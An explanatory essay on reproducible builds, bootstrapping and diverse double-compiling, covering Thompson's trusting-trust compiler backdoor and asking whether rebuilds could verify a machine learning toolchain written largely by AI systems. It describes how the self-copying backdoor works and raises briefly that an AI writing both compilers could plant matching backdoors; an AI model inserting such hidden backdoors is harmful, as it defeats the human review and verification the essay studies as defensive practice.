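# Bootstrappable and reproducible builds, and whether they could test an AI-built machine learning toolchain

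## What a rebuild from source can test

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language. Other programs translate it into a binary, a file of numbers that a processor carries out as instructions. Most people download a binary that someone else has made and assume that it came from the source code published beside it. The Reproducible Builds project points out that they usually have no way to confirm this.

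Two practices from free and open-source software can test that assumption. In a reproducible build, anyone who repeats the build with the same source, environment and instructions gets the same bytes, and so can check a published binary by rebuilding it. A bootstrappable build starts from source code and a very small binary, and needs no earlier binaries of the software it produces. Both practices developed around compilers and operating systems. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) proposes extending reproducible builds to machine learning, where AI systems now write a growing share of the code.

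### From text to running bytes

About the smallest program that does anything hands the number 42 back to the operating system and stops. Raiter (1999), in *A Whirlwind Tutorial on Creating Really Teensy ELF Executables for Linux*, starts from it. In the programming language C it takes one line:

`int main(void) { return 42; }`

No processor can run that line. To get a file that can run, a programmer types the command `gcc`, the name of a widely used compiler. *The Compiler and Toolchain*, a set of university slides (Blanton and Alphonce, 2023), describes this command as a driver that starts four tools in turn. The preprocessor handles lines that begin with a # sign, mostly by pasting in other files; the program above has no such lines. The compiler proper turns C into assembly language, a human-readable notation specific to one family of processors. The assembler turns assembly language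 into machine code, the numbers that the processor runs, and puts them in an object file. The linker joins one or more object files with the ready-made routines they use from libraries and writes an executable, the file that the operating system can start.

Raiter also wrote the program in assembly language for the 32-bit Intel processors of the time. One version has three instructions, and the assembler's listing gives the bytes for each.

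| Bytes in the file | Assembly language | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| B8 01 00 00 00 | `mov eax, 1` | Puts 1, the code for "exit", where the operating system will look for a request |
| BB 2A 00 00 00 | `mov ebx, 42` | Puts 42 where the operating system will look for the result |
| CD 80 | `int 0x80` | Passes control to the operating system, which ends the program |

Programmers usually write bytes in base 16, where 42 is 2A. So at this scale a person can find the source's 42 in the binary by eye.

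Most of an ordinary executable is harder to trace to its source, because the author of the program did not write it. In the C version, the linker adds a start-up routine that runs first, prepares some information for the program, and then calls the one line of C. An intermediate version of Raiter's program ended by calling a library routine named `_exit`. When he told the linker to leave out the standard libraries, linking failed because nothing else supplied that routine. *Building C Programs* (Dondero, 2019) shows the same dependence on library code in a program that prints "hello, world". After preprocessing, compiling and assembling, the printing routine is still only a name, and the linker then adds its code from the C library.

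The C version came to 3,998 bytes on Raiter's machine. In a later, much smaller version, he found a 28-byte section where the assembler had recorded its own name. He cut everything he could do without, which left 91 bytes: a 52-byte header, a 32-byte table for loading the file into memory, and seven bytes of instructions. He wrote that he could then account for every byte. Nobody does this for the programs people use every day, which are millions of bytes long.

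Anyone with a hex editor could change the 2A in that file to 2B. The program would then return 43, although its source would still contain 42, and the altered file would differ from the original by one bit. In *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) defend requiring bit-for-bit identity on the grounds that a single bit may separate a safe program from an insecure one.

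### Four claims about a program

Suppose someone offers the 42 program for download with its source. A user who calls the download trustworthy might mean any of four things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

| Claim | In the case of the 42 program | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The binary matches its source | The published file is what the line of C produces | Reproducible builds: repeat the build and compare the bytes |
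| Anyone can rebuild the binary without trusting earlier binaries | Nobody has to take an existing copy of `gcc` on faith | Bootstrappable builds; for an existing compiler, a test called diverse double-compiling |
| The source is free of faults and backdoors | 42 is the right number, and the program does nothing else | Source review, testing and formal proof |
| People understand the source | Someone can explain the line and predict the effect of changing it | People reading, explaining and altering the code |

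A rebuild can test whether a binary matches its source. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit by bit. People check this by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from a whole file, which in practice match only if the files are identical. The comparison catches tampering that happens after the programmers have finished, which reviewers can't find by reading the source because the added code never appears there. In December 2020, news broke that attackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' Orion software at build time, which led to a severe data breach across several branches of the US government (Lamb and Zacchiroli, *Reproducible Builds*, 2021).

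A build can be repeatable without anyone having repeated it. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* uses the term "verified reproducible build" only for builds whose results an independent party has reproduced. To repeat a build, that party needs to know the exact source version, tools and commands used.

In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an outsider can reproduce a published package using only public information. They tried to automatically rebuild 34,005 packages from four public registries, the sites from which programmers download software components. Depending on the registry, roughly 53 to 87% of the rebuilds that ran to completion matched the published package, counting those that differed only in details such as documentation or packaging data. The biggest obstacle was working out which revision of the source the publisher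 had used. These rates somewhat overstate how much of each registry can be reproduced, since between 14.7 and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to a source repository, and the rebuild experiment excluded packages without a public repository. A failure to match is also weak evidence of tampering, because most of the remaining mismatches came from causes such as unrecorded versions of build tools and files generated by the publisher's build service.

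Even a perfect match leaves the compiler out of account. Rebuilders, the independent parties who repeat published builds, need a compiler too. If they all use the same compromised one, Drexel and colleagues note, the result can contain malicious code and still be completely reproducible. Every checksum agrees, and every copy is bad. (Ken Thompson explained in 1984 how such a compiler could pass its backdoor on to later compilers while their source stayed clean.)

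The obvious remedy is to rebuild the compiler from source as well, but this often requires an existing compiler, because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. The Bootstrappable Builds project, which works on this problem, compares it to making yoghurt, where the first step is to add yoghurt to milk. An executable that a rebuild has to take as given is called its binary seed. Linux distributions, which package the operating system together with its programs, have traditionally started from a set of ready-made binaries. For one distribution, GNU Guix, these seeds came to about 250 megabytes, and GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* calls auditing them "next to impossible". On two common processor families, Guix can now start from a seed of 357 bytes instead.

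In diverse double-compiling, the tester instead keeps the existing compiler and uses a second, independent one to check whether the existing binary corresponds to its source.

Whether a build starts from a small seed is independent of whether its output matches the published file. A team could build a compiler up from a few hundred bytes and still get a different file, for example because the build writes the current date into it. The team would then know what its own compiler was built from, but would have learned nothing definite about the one everyone else had downloaded.

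Neither kind of rebuild checks the quality of the source. *What is the goal of reproducible builds?* (Wiedemann, 2019), a message to the Reproducible Builds mailing list, gives the example of a program that prints "2+2=5", which is wrong but perfectly reproducible. The message lists faults in the source among the things the project does not try to address. The discussion concerned a real case, in which a compiler's optimisations (changes meant to make programs faster) had turned minor mistakes in other people's code into major ones. The optimisations were probably not a deliberate backdoor. Many Linux distributions shipped them, and because they were in the compiler's published source, a faithful rebuild would have included them too.

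Rebuilding occasionally reveals a fault by accident. Lamb and Zacchiroli report that GBrowse, a program for viewing genomes, failed to build identically twice because each build generated a new secret key. The mismatch led developers to notice that everyone who installed a given package had received the same key. Such discoveries are useful, but they don't replace reviewing the source code. Lamb and Zacchiroli write that confidence in source code normally comes from someone auditing it "or, more likely", from users simply trusting its developers.

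Comparing bytes cannot show whether people understand the source code. This is easy to overlook because understanding is usually part of how source code is defined. Drexel and colleagues define it as software in the form in which a human originally typed it, made up of instructions that programmers can understand. If a person typed every line, then presumably at least one person once had some idea what each line was for. Understanding is separate from correctness, though. A programmer may understand a routine thoroughly and miss the bug in it, and a machine-checked proof could establish that a program meets its specification even if nobody could explain how the program works.

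### The layers of a machine learning toolchain

A toolchain, in the ordinary sense, is the set of programs that turn source code into running software: compiler, assembler, linker, libraries and build scripts. A machine learning toolchain is everything that someone needs in order to train a model and run it, and the ordinary toolchain is only one part of it. From the bottom up, with the data that goes in and the weights that come out:

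1. The processors are the CPU, which runs ordinary programs, and the GPU, a chip that manufacturers first designed for graphics and that does most of the arithmetic in training.
2. Firmware and microcode are low-level programs, normally from the hardware's manufacturer, that start and control the hardware underneath the operating system.
3. The operating system's kernel, usually Linux, divides the machine among other programs and answers their requests, such as the request to exit in the example above.
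4. The GPU driver is the software through which programs send work to the GPU.
5. The ordinary toolchain builds most of the other software on this list.
6. GPU compilers translate code for the GPU into the instructions of a particular generation of chip.
7. GPU libraries supply fast ready-made routines for the operations that models use most, and the best-known are those that the chipmaker Nvidia provides for CUDA, its programming platform, among them cuDNN for neural networks.
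8. The framework, for example PyTorch, lets researchers describe a model and its training without programming the GPU directly.
9. The training code loads the data, cuts text into units, measures the model's error and adjusts the model to reduce it.
10. The training data and settings are the documents that the model learns from and the choices, such as the learning rate and the starting values for random numbers, with which a training run begins.
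11. The weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training produces and that determine what the model does.

The four claims fit a compiler exactly, since people worked them out for compilers and the programs that compilers build. They fit a model's weights less well, because no weight corresponds to a line of training code in the way that one byte of the 42 program's binary corresponds to one number in its source. Hatta argues that the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software and the hardware jointly determine the result. Someone who receives only the weights, or only the training code, can neither rebuild the model nor check that the weights came from the training described. He adds that no one can audit a model with a trillion weights by reading it.

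### When AI systems write the source

People wrote the source code for much of the software on that list, but this is changing. Hatta describes the case of chardet, a library that detects which character encoding a text uses. Its long-time maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had an AI coding agent rewrite it from the ground up in roughly five working days, and the result became a public controversy in March 2026. An analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. A rebuilder would check the new chardet the same way as the old one, by fetching the source, repeating the build and comparing the bytes, because the procedure doesn't depend on who or what wrote the source.

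Suppose that AI systems had written most of a machine learning toolchain, including the compilers, the GPU libraries, the framework and the training code, while people set the goals and checked the results without reading every change. Suppose a team of humans then rebuilt it all from source, starting from a few hundred bytes they had read themselves, and the resulting files matched the laboratory's byte for byte wherever an exact match is possible. The central question is which claim this would justify: that humans can regenerate the toolchain without the AI systems that wrote it, that humans have verified it, or only that one set of files produces another.

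## The trusting-trust attack and the test of compiling twice

In June 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported to the US Air Force on the security of Multics, an operating system. One of the weaknesses they described was in its compiler for PL/I, a programming language. The compiler was self-hosting, meaning it was written in the language it compiles, so an intruder who hid a trap door in the existing copy could make it reappear in every later copy. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, quotes Karger and Schell as saying that such trap doors were more complex than others but "quite practical to implement".

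Ken Thompson, who had created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, took the idea from that report and built a working version at Bell Labs, probably in early 1975. He described it in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, which was published in 1984 as "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A trusting-trust attack, named after the lecture, is a backdoor in a compiler binary that copies itself into later compilers even though their source code is clean.

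### A backdoor that is not in the source

Thompson built up to the attack in three steps. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) goes through them using Thompson's own code.

The attack starts from a program that prints its own source code. An instruction that quoted the whole program would have to contain itself, so the program instead stores its text as data, with a gap where the data itself belongs. It then uses the data twice, once as the text to print and once to fill the gap. A backdoor needs this trick to survive in the next compiler, because it has to write out its own code in full.

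Next comes something quite innocent. Programmers in C write a line break as the two characters `\n`, and the compiler has to turn them into a single byte, number 10. The part of the compiler that does so can look like this:

`if (c == 'n') c = '\n';`

The definition is circular. It works only if the compiler that translates this line can already translate `\n`, and the first time anyone writes the line, no such compiler exists. So the programmer writes `c = 10` instead, compiles the compiler and installs it, and then changes the source to the version above. From that day the number 10 appears nowhere in the source. Each compiler binary gets it from the one before. The compiler for Rust, a more recent language, is in the same position: it produces the right byte for a newline, although its current source never states which byte that is. Nobody is harmed by this, but it establishes that a fact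 can pass from binary to binary for years without appearing in the text that people review. (Whether AI models can inherit something comparable from the earlier models that helped to build them is a question of its own.)

Thompson then passed on a backdoor the same way the number 10 gets passed on. He made two changes to the compiler's source. The first checks whether the compiler is compiling `login`, the program that asks Unix users for their passwords, and if so adds a secret password. The second checks whether the compiler is compiling itself, and if so adds both changes. He compiled this source once, installed the binary and put the clean source back.

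At a conference in March 2023, Thompson remarked that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox asked for it and received 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, which he ran on an emulator of an early version of Unix. The code is in the part of the compiler that reads input line by line. When it reaches the line of `login` that encrypts the password a user has typed, it appends an instruction that also accepts the password "codenih". When it reaches certain distinctive lines of the compiler's source, it appends calls to itself, and at the end of that source it adds its own complete text. If a user runs the compiler only to display the preprocessed source, the code does nothing, so the output looks normal.

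Cox's clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the one with the backdoor was 12,918. When he used each to compile the same clean compiler source, each output was the same size as the compiler that produced it. The tampered compiler's output differed from it only because the binary contains the name of its source file, and after one more round the output matched the compiler exactly. He installed the tampered compiler, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih". Cox had imagined that such an attack would need complicated work deep inside a compiler, and was surprised that it only substituted text. He also wrote a version for the current Go compiler, which makes a program that should print "hello, world" announce a backdoor instead.

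Thompson tried his version of the attack on a neighbouring group at Bell Labs. He got them to copy the tampered compiler, and their `login` program eventually acquired the backdoor. Because of a bug, the program text that the compiler carried inside it grew by one byte each time the compiler compiled itself. The group noticed and experimented until the backdoor stopped reproducing. Wheeler's dissertation states that nobody ever detected the attack. Wheeler later corrected this in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, adding that he knows of no evidence that the group recognised the oddity as an attack. Thompson isn't sure whether they did. A future attacker could easily avoid the bug by checking whether the tampered compiler reproduces itself exactly.

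### Why ordinary checks miss it

Cox's run shows that reading a compiler's source and recompiling it, probably the first check a suspicious user would think of, fails because the suspect compiler does the recompiling.

Compiler developers have a stricter routine, which Wheeler calls the compiler bootstrap test. They compile the compiler with itself, compile it again with the result, and check that the last two binaries are the same. This catches many accidental errors. But Thompson's compiler also passes, because its binary stops changing at 12,918 bytes, just as a clean compiler's does at 10,724.

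Testing the compiler's behavior is not much better, because the backdoor acts on only two of all the programs someone might compile. Reading the machine code is impractical for a compiler of normal size. Thompson had even altered the disassembler, the tool that turns machine code back into readable assembly language, to hide the additions.

A tester could instead compile the same source with a second, independent compiler and compare the output with the suspect binary. The files will differ whether or not anyone has tampered, because two compilers almost never choose the same machine instructions for a large program. The tester would then have to show that the two different files always behave alike, and no general method can decide this. If one existed, two programs could apply it to themselves, then behave differently if the result was "equivalent" and the same if the result was "different",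 so the method would be wrong in either case.

Several people had proposed using a second compiler to remove a possible backdoor, an idea Wheeler traces to a 1984 paper by Draper. Each user had to recompile the compiler before using it, and then had to trust the second compiler instead. None of these people noted that a tester could reproduce the original compiler's binary byte for byte.

### Compiling twice

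In 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer sketched how to do so in a few sentences. Wheeler developed the idea in a 2005 conference paper and then in the dissertation, and named it diverse double-compiling (DDC).

Let A be the suspect compiler binary and s its published source. According to its makers, an earlier compiler P built A, and P came from source p. Let T be a second compiler, independent of all these. Write c(source, compiler) for the file that a compiler produces from a source. The makers' claim is then that A = c(s, P). The tester does three things:

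1. Compile p with T, which gives a compiler X = c(p, T).
2. Compile s with X, which gives Y = c(s, X).
3. Compare Y with A, byte by byte.

X and P will be different files because different compilers made them, but they should do the same thing when they run because they come from the same source p. Wheeler illustrates this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into two different binaries, and both binaries will print 4. X and P are likewise two binaries of one program, and their output is a compiled compiler. Given the same s, both should write the same file. DDC requires identical output only from X and P, which are the same compiler translated by two different compilers. Wheeler reports that readers keep assuming it requires identical output from different compilers.

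Suppose someone had applied the test to Thompson's compiler. It compiled itself, so p and s are the same text. The table combines the sizes that Cox measured with results worked out by assuming that T can compile 1970s C and has no backdoor of its own.

| Step | If A is clean | If A is tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| Take the suspect binary A | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| Let A compile its own source: c(s, A) | 10,724 bytes, same as A | 12,918 bytes, same as A |
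| Compile p with T to get X | A working compiler, unlike A in its bytes, with no backdoor | The same X |
| Compile s with X to get Y | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Compare Y with A | Identical | Different |

A tampered compiler passes the check in the second row. The check is still worth doing, because a tester who cannot reproduce A by the makers' own method has some setting or version wrong and will not reproduce it through T either. If A has been tampered with, its backdoor cannot copy itself into Y, because A takes no part in making Y.

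The comparison is informative even if T is not fully trusted. If T contained an unrelated backdoor that spoiled X, Y would not match a clean A, and the tester would have a false alarm to investigate. The danger is that T plants the same tampering in X that A contains. Y would then also be 12,918 bytes, and the tampered compiler would pass. Cox concludes that when the files agree, either both compilers are clean or both have the same backdoor.

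### The assumptions and the proofs

Wheeler set out the argument in formal logic. A program called Prover9 found the proofs and a separate one, Ivy, checked them. The conclusions therefore almost certainly follow from the premises, and any error is more likely to be in the premises themselves.

For his main result he needs two of them, besides definitions:

- T translates p accurately.
- The compiler that p describes, once accurately compiled, translates s accurately.

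A binary corresponds exactly to its source if it does everything the source specifies and nothing else. An accurate translation, by definition, produces such a binary. The two premises imply that X translates s accurately, so Y corresponds exactly to s. If A is identical to Y, then A also corresponds exactly to s, regardless of who built A or handled it afterwards.

This would be of little use if uncorrupted compilers regularly failed the test, so Wheeler also proved that they pass under normal conditions. This proof needs more premises. A must have been compiled from s by P, and P must correspond to p. T must translate p accurately. The compiler described by p must also be deterministic and portable when it compiles s, which means that it writes the same output every time and on each of the machines involved. If these premises hold, Y and A are equal. Usually an older compiler built P, and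 a short additional proof shows that P corresponds to p if that compiler translated p accurately.

A mismatch therefore means that at least one of these conditions failed, but the tester can't tell which from the mismatch alone. The cause could be a backdoor, a wrong compiler option, a missing version number, or a date that the build wrote into the file. A compiler that corresponds perfectly to its source can still fail the test, for instance if someone has added instructions to it that do nothing.

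Some of the practical assumptions are more dangerous to break than others. The main proof does not depend on determinism. If the compiler picks its output partly at random, or the tester has the wrong settings, the likely result is a false alarm, which wastes time. A false pass can come from a T that shares the tampering, tampering within p, or a corrupted comparison. The tester must also have obtained A and the sources without interference, and the machine running the test must not subvert it.

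T only needs to compile one program, p, and support any non-standard language features that p uses. It can be slow or nondeterministic, and it can have bugs that p doesn't trigger. Wheeler uses "trusted" to mean only that there is good reason to think T contains nothing that would affect this test.

### Tiny C, Lisp and GCC

There was no public evidence that anyone had tried DDC before Wheeler's 2005 paper. In 2004, a contributor to a mailing list for GCC, the most widely used free C compiler, wrote that everybody rather hoped someone else was doing it.

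Wheeler first tried the test on the Tiny C Compiler, tcc, by Fabrice Bellard. He built three successive versions, each with the help of the one before, and treated the last as the suspect. The trusted compiler, T, was GCC. The first attempt failed, and finding the reasons took a lot of work. One was a bug in how tcc handled certain small negative numbers. Because of it, a tcc compiled by GCC wrote some instructions in three bytes, while a tcc compiled by tcc wrote the same instructions in six. The bug could make tcc generate wrong code for some programs, but when tcc compiled itself, the only result was slightly longer code. Another reason was that tcc stored one type of number in twelve bytes when it needs only ten. The source never set the last two, so they held whatever was already in memory. These bytes had no effect in normal use, but either problem alone was enough to make the comparison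 fail. Wheeler changed the source to avoid them, and he compared tcc's library in a form without embedded dates. After that, the compiler and the library matched bit for bit.

The match is evidence that the procedure works on a real compiler, but it's rather weak evidence that tcc was clean, since Wheeler had also used GCC to build the first of the three versions. If GCC had contained a backdoor aimed at tcc, both sides of the comparison might have inherited it.

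The Lisp trial used a real backdoor. Wolfgang Goerigk had written a correct compiler for a small Lisp language and a malicious counterpart that performs Thompson's attack. Wheeler adapted both to run under an ordinary Lisp system, which also served as T. Both compilers translated a factorial program correctly, and each reproduced itself from the correct source. They behaved differently only when compiling a program called "login". DDC produced a file that was identical to the correct compiler and different from the malicious one. Among the differences, Wheeler found code that checked whether the input matched the pattern of a login program, a check that a correct compiler does not need.

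Wheeler used GCC to test the method at scale. His colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to reproduce the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. He failed, even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because Fedora's record of the build was incomplete. (Solarin and colleagues met the same obstacle in package registries.) Wheeler therefore built the C compiler from GCC 3.0.4 himself to serve as the suspect, and used Intel's commercial compiler, icc, as T. He chose this old version partly because icc could not easily compile several newer ones.

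Three problems interfered with the test. GCC's binary contains the name of the directory it was built in, so the test had to use the same directory name. The build instructions contained a command in a form that current systems no longer accept. The worst problem involved a support library called libiberty. According to GCC's documentation, the build process recompiles everything at each stage, but it reused libiberty from the previous stage, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. Wheeler corrected the build process for both builds, and the results then matched bit for bit.

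He left the assembler, linker, standard C library and operating system out of the GCC test. He could have included them by treating them as parts of the compiler, but that would have taken more work.

Wheeler had built the suspect compiler himself in all three trials. The trials show that DDC is feasible, that it can catch a real trusting-trust backdoor, and that it can detect two stray bytes. They provide no evidence that a compiler distributed by someone else is trustworthy.

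### Later uses

The first public case of that kind that Wheeler knows of, apart from his own work, involves GNU Mes, a small C compiler that the GNU Guix distribution uses as a starting point for building larger ones. Developers compiled Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc as well, and got the same file each time. Wheeler welcomes this but says the test was limited because three of the compilers were versions of GCC and the systems shared many other components, such as the Linux kernel and the C library.

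He also lists two academic projects in which researchers staged the attack to detect it. In 2018 Yrjan Skrimstad of the University of Oslo put a trusting-trust backdoor into the Go compiler and exposed it with DDC, using three starting compilers instead of two. In 2023 Niklas Rosencrantz did something similar in a master's thesis at KTH in Stockholm, with an imagined theft of Bitcoin as the motive.

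That is a short list for a method that has been public since 2005. One reason may be the effort the test takes, as Wheeler's own trials showed. He did not expect most users to run it themselves, and proposed that reputable organisations run it for important compilers and publish checksums of the matching source and binary. Rebuilders do something similar for ordinary packages. This arrangement works because DDC is done after the fact, so the makers of the compiler can go on building and distributing it as before, and different people can repeat the test with different choices of T.

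### Who vouches for the second compiler?

DDC seems to replace unverified trust in A with unverified trust in T. This raises the question of why a tester who has such a trustworthy compiler wouldn't use it for everything.

Wheeler answers that T may be unfit for daily use because it is slow, lacks features or generates code for the wrong processor. T only has to be good enough to verify A, so it can be a small, simple compiler, which is easier to verify than a production one. He also argues that relying on T alone would recreate the problem, since an attacker could later succeed by corrupting only T. With DDC, the attacker has to corrupt both A and T in matching ways. The defender can choose T after the attacker has committed to a plan, and can write one privately. Each additional T is another compiler that the attacker must have foreseen.

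How much assurance this gives depends on how independent T is, and Wheeler offers advice on that but no proof. T should share no ancestry with A, and ideally no version of A ever compiled any version of T. A compiler from long before A existed is a good choice if the tester can show that the old copy is authentic, because its developers could hardly have planned for a compiler nobody had written. Running the test on another type of processor and operating system also helps. Wheeler argued that icc was independent of GCC partly on legal grounds. Intel would have risked a copyright suit by copying GCC's code into a commercial product, so the two compilers probably had little code in common.

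A well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson seems to weaken this argument. They had many programmers write the same program separately and found that the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that the experiment studied accidental errors. Two teams may well make mistakes over the same hard passage in a specification, but they won't both accidentally write a backdoor that recognises one particular compiler and copies itself into it. He concedes that two compilers could make the same unintentional mistake on p and s, and that DDC would then miss it.

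This reply works against coincidence, but it is weaker if one organisation supplied both compilers or one AI system wrote both, because a matching backdoor would then not require two attackers to coordinate. There is also still a regress. A tester can check T by DDC with another compiler, and check that compiler with yet another, but must at some point stop and give other reasons for confidence. The alternative defence addresses this problem by starting from a seed small enough for a person to read.

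### Tampering below the compiler

Thompson warned in his lecture that he could instead have tampered with an assembler, a loader (the program that puts other programs into memory) or hardware microcode, and that tampering is harder to find in lower-level programs.

Wheeler has a good answer for software, which is that "the compiler" in DDC can be any set of programs for which the tester has source. A can include the assembler, the linker, the operating system, or even everything that runs on the machine, and s is then the source code for all of it. Including more programs adds work but doesn't change the logic of the test. The tester reads A from a disk that A isn't controlling and compiles on a different system.

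Compiling twice can check only software whose source code the tester has, so the tester still has to trust any driver or library that a manufacturer supplies only as a binary.

Hardware is harder still to test, though Wheeler maintains that DDC applies to chips in principle. He says that chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks whose suppliers typically forbid them to learn what is inside, and that there is no simple way to check whether two chips are equal, as there is for files. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor in which the malicious addition could be as small as a single logic gate. Wheeler mentions an X-ray technique that might one day let designers compare a finished chip with its plans, and calls this an area for future research. Until then, using different processors for the test protects the comparison against a single corrupt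 chip, but it doesn't protect a user who later runs a good A on a corrupt chip.

### Whether anyone would bother

Wheeler argues that the threat is serious, first because a tampered compiler that many people use would give an attacker access for years to everything they build with it, including the systems of people who review all their source code. Before DDC, this attack also had no known remedy, unlike other ways of planting malicious code.

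He then cites attacks on development software. In 2009 a virus called Induc infected installations of the Delphi compiler, and every program they compiled carried it. In 2015 attackers got developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software, and one security firm estimated that more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps ended up with malicious code. In the ShadowHammer operation, disclosed in 2019, a one-line change to the development software at several games companies linked a malicious library into their products.

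These cases show that attackers target compilers and build tools, but they are weaker evidence for Thompson's particular attack. A developer with the counterfeit Xcode, for example, could remove the backdoor by installing the real one, because it did not depend on copying itself through Apple's clean source. The closest match on Wheeler's page is a story that a programmer, Mike Stute, told from memory on a question-and-answer site. He said that a former graduate student had altered a compiler so that it altered itself again when recompiled and also put a secret password into the login program.

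Cox describes a similar situation but draws the opposite conclusion, that attackers don't need anything as sophisticated as Thompson's backdoor, because hardly anyone checks that binaries match their source and programmers download and run strangers' code all the time. This is a persuasive account of what attackers do now, but a less persuasive reason to ignore the attack. The attack is relatively unattractive only while easier routes stay open, and people are working to close them, partly through reproducible builds. The lack of confirmed cases isn't very informative either, because few compilers have undergone a test that would detect such a backdoor.

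### A match on harmful source

Even when the binaries match, the source may be harmful, as with any faithful rebuild. In 2016, users found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls into the programs it compiled to report on their use. Wheeler cites this as an example of something DDC would not typically detect.

He still considers the result valuable because it lets people review source code, which programmers read every day, instead of the machine code of a large compiler, which nobody can review. The benefit depends on someone reading the source. If AI systems had written s and people had not reviewed every change, they would learn from a match only that the binary corresponds to source code they don't know.

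Reading the source may not be enough, either. In 2003 someone tried to slip two lines into the Linux kernel's source that would have opened a backdoor. The lines used a single equals sign, which sets a value in C, where a reader would expect the double equals sign that tests one. The developers' change-tracking tools flagged the insertion, and the developers then saw what it was.

The tester has to read p as well as s. Wheeler describes what he calls a pop-up attack, on a compiler whose versions each build the next. An attacker who can alter the source, but not the binaries, adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. The binary of version 2 compiles version 3, so the binary of version 3 has the backdoor while its source is clean. If a tester then applies DDC to version 3, with the source of version 2 as p, even a T with no backdoor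 will compile p's backdoor into X. X will insert the backdoor into Y, and Y will match A. The premise that the compiler described by p translates s accurately is false here, and the tester can discover this only by reading p. Wheeler therefore recommends running DDC on each release before anyone compiles with it, and reviewing every change between versions, because someone who compared only the first and last would see nothing wrong.

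## Rebuilding the same binary bit for bit

Harmless details such as directory names and dates repeatedly caused mismatches in Wheeler's comparisons. A Linux distribution that wants outsiders to be able to check its packages has to deal with such differences in tens of thousands of programs, most of which other people wrote. Debian, a large volunteer-run distribution, has been removing them for about twelve years. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a conference talk about that work, Levsen (2026) counted 4,347 bugs of this kind that developers had fixed and another 262 patches waiting.

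### Record, repeat, compare

Whoever builds the package first has to record how. Debian's build machines write a `.buildinfo` file, which contains checksums of the source and of the finished packages and lists the exact versions of the tools and libraries in the build environment. A second party can then repeat the build:

1. Fetch the source and the `.buildinfo` file.
2. Set up an otherwise bare system with the listed versions, which often means getting old ones from an archive.
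3. Run the same build instructions.
4. Compute the checksum of the result and compare it with the checksum of the published package.
5. If they differ, find the bytes responsible and the build step that wrote them.

A program called rebuilderd automates the first four steps for Debian, Arch Linux, Fedora and Tails.

A developer can also build twice on one machine, which catches many accidental differences. But an attacker who controls that machine can tamper with both builds in the same way, so detecting tampering requires a second build somewhere the first builder doesn't control.

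The Reproducible Builds project also runs a stress test that builds each package twice, in environments made as different as possible. Its tool disorderfs, for example, is a file system that deliberately varies the information it gives programs about files. van der Waa, Levsen and kpcyrd (2025), developers from Debian and Arch Linux, call the ten years of such tests "just theory" because in practice they want to match the packages that a distribution actually publishes. The stress test is still the better way to find causes of variation, including ones that haven't yet affected a published package.

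### Where the differences come from

Levsen's slide on common causes lists "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice and then "all the rest". The usual causes and their fixes are these:

| Cause | How it gets into the file | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A build tool writes the current date into a program, manual page or archive | Take the date from the source |
| File order | The build packs files in whatever order the file system lists them | Sort the list first |
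| Paths | The compiler records the directory of the source, mostly for debugging | Build in a fixed directory, or have the compiler replace the path |
| Locale and time zone | Sorting rules, date formats and local time depend on the machine's settings | Set one locale and use universal time |
| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once and add their results as they finish | Collect the results and write them in a fixed order |
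| Random identifiers | A tool gives each new file a fresh random number | Compute the identifier from the contents |

The manual for pandoc, a document converter, gives an example of the last fix. Pandoc can compute a PDF file's identifier from the document's contents and a fixed date, so the same document always gets the same identifier.

Dates are the easiest cause to follow through a whole build. U-Boot is a program that starts up small computers, and when it runs it prints its version and a build date. Suppose two people build the same source two days apart. The two checksums will have nothing in common, and nobody can work out from them whether the files differ in one place or in thousands. Diffoscope, a comparison tool that the Reproducible Builds project develops, opens both files, unpacks any archives inside them and turns what it finds into readable text where it can. Here the important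 part of its output would be two lines:

```
-U-Boot 2023.01 (May 04 2026 - 09:15:00 +0000)
+U-Boot 2023.01 (May 06 2026 - 17:40:00 +0000)
```

The fix is to give both builds the same date. The project proposed a standard way of doing this, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Its value is a number of seconds since the start of 1970 in universal time. U-Boot's documentation gives this command:

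`SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1672531200 make`

The number equals 19,358 days of 86,400 seconds, which gives 00:00 on 1 January 2023. Both people's copies now print "Jan 01 2023 - 00:00:00 +0000", and if the date was the only difference between the files, they are now identical.

Reproducible Builds argues that the time of a build is meaningless once people have properly recorded the source and the environment, because anyone can build old software later. A date from the version history or the changelog is more useful to a reader, even if putting it in place of the real build date may seem dishonest. The specification of SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, the variable that sets this date, was first published in 2015. A section on "clamping", added in 2017, explains that a tool can keep timestamps older than the chosen date and replace only the later ones.

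A program that reads the variable can still produce different output on different machines. If it converts 1672531200 to local time, a build in New York will record 7 p.m. on 31 December 2022, while a build in London will record midnight on 1 January 2023. In July 2026, Reproducible Builds catalogued a problem of this type in the font editor FontForge, whose output varies with the time zone.

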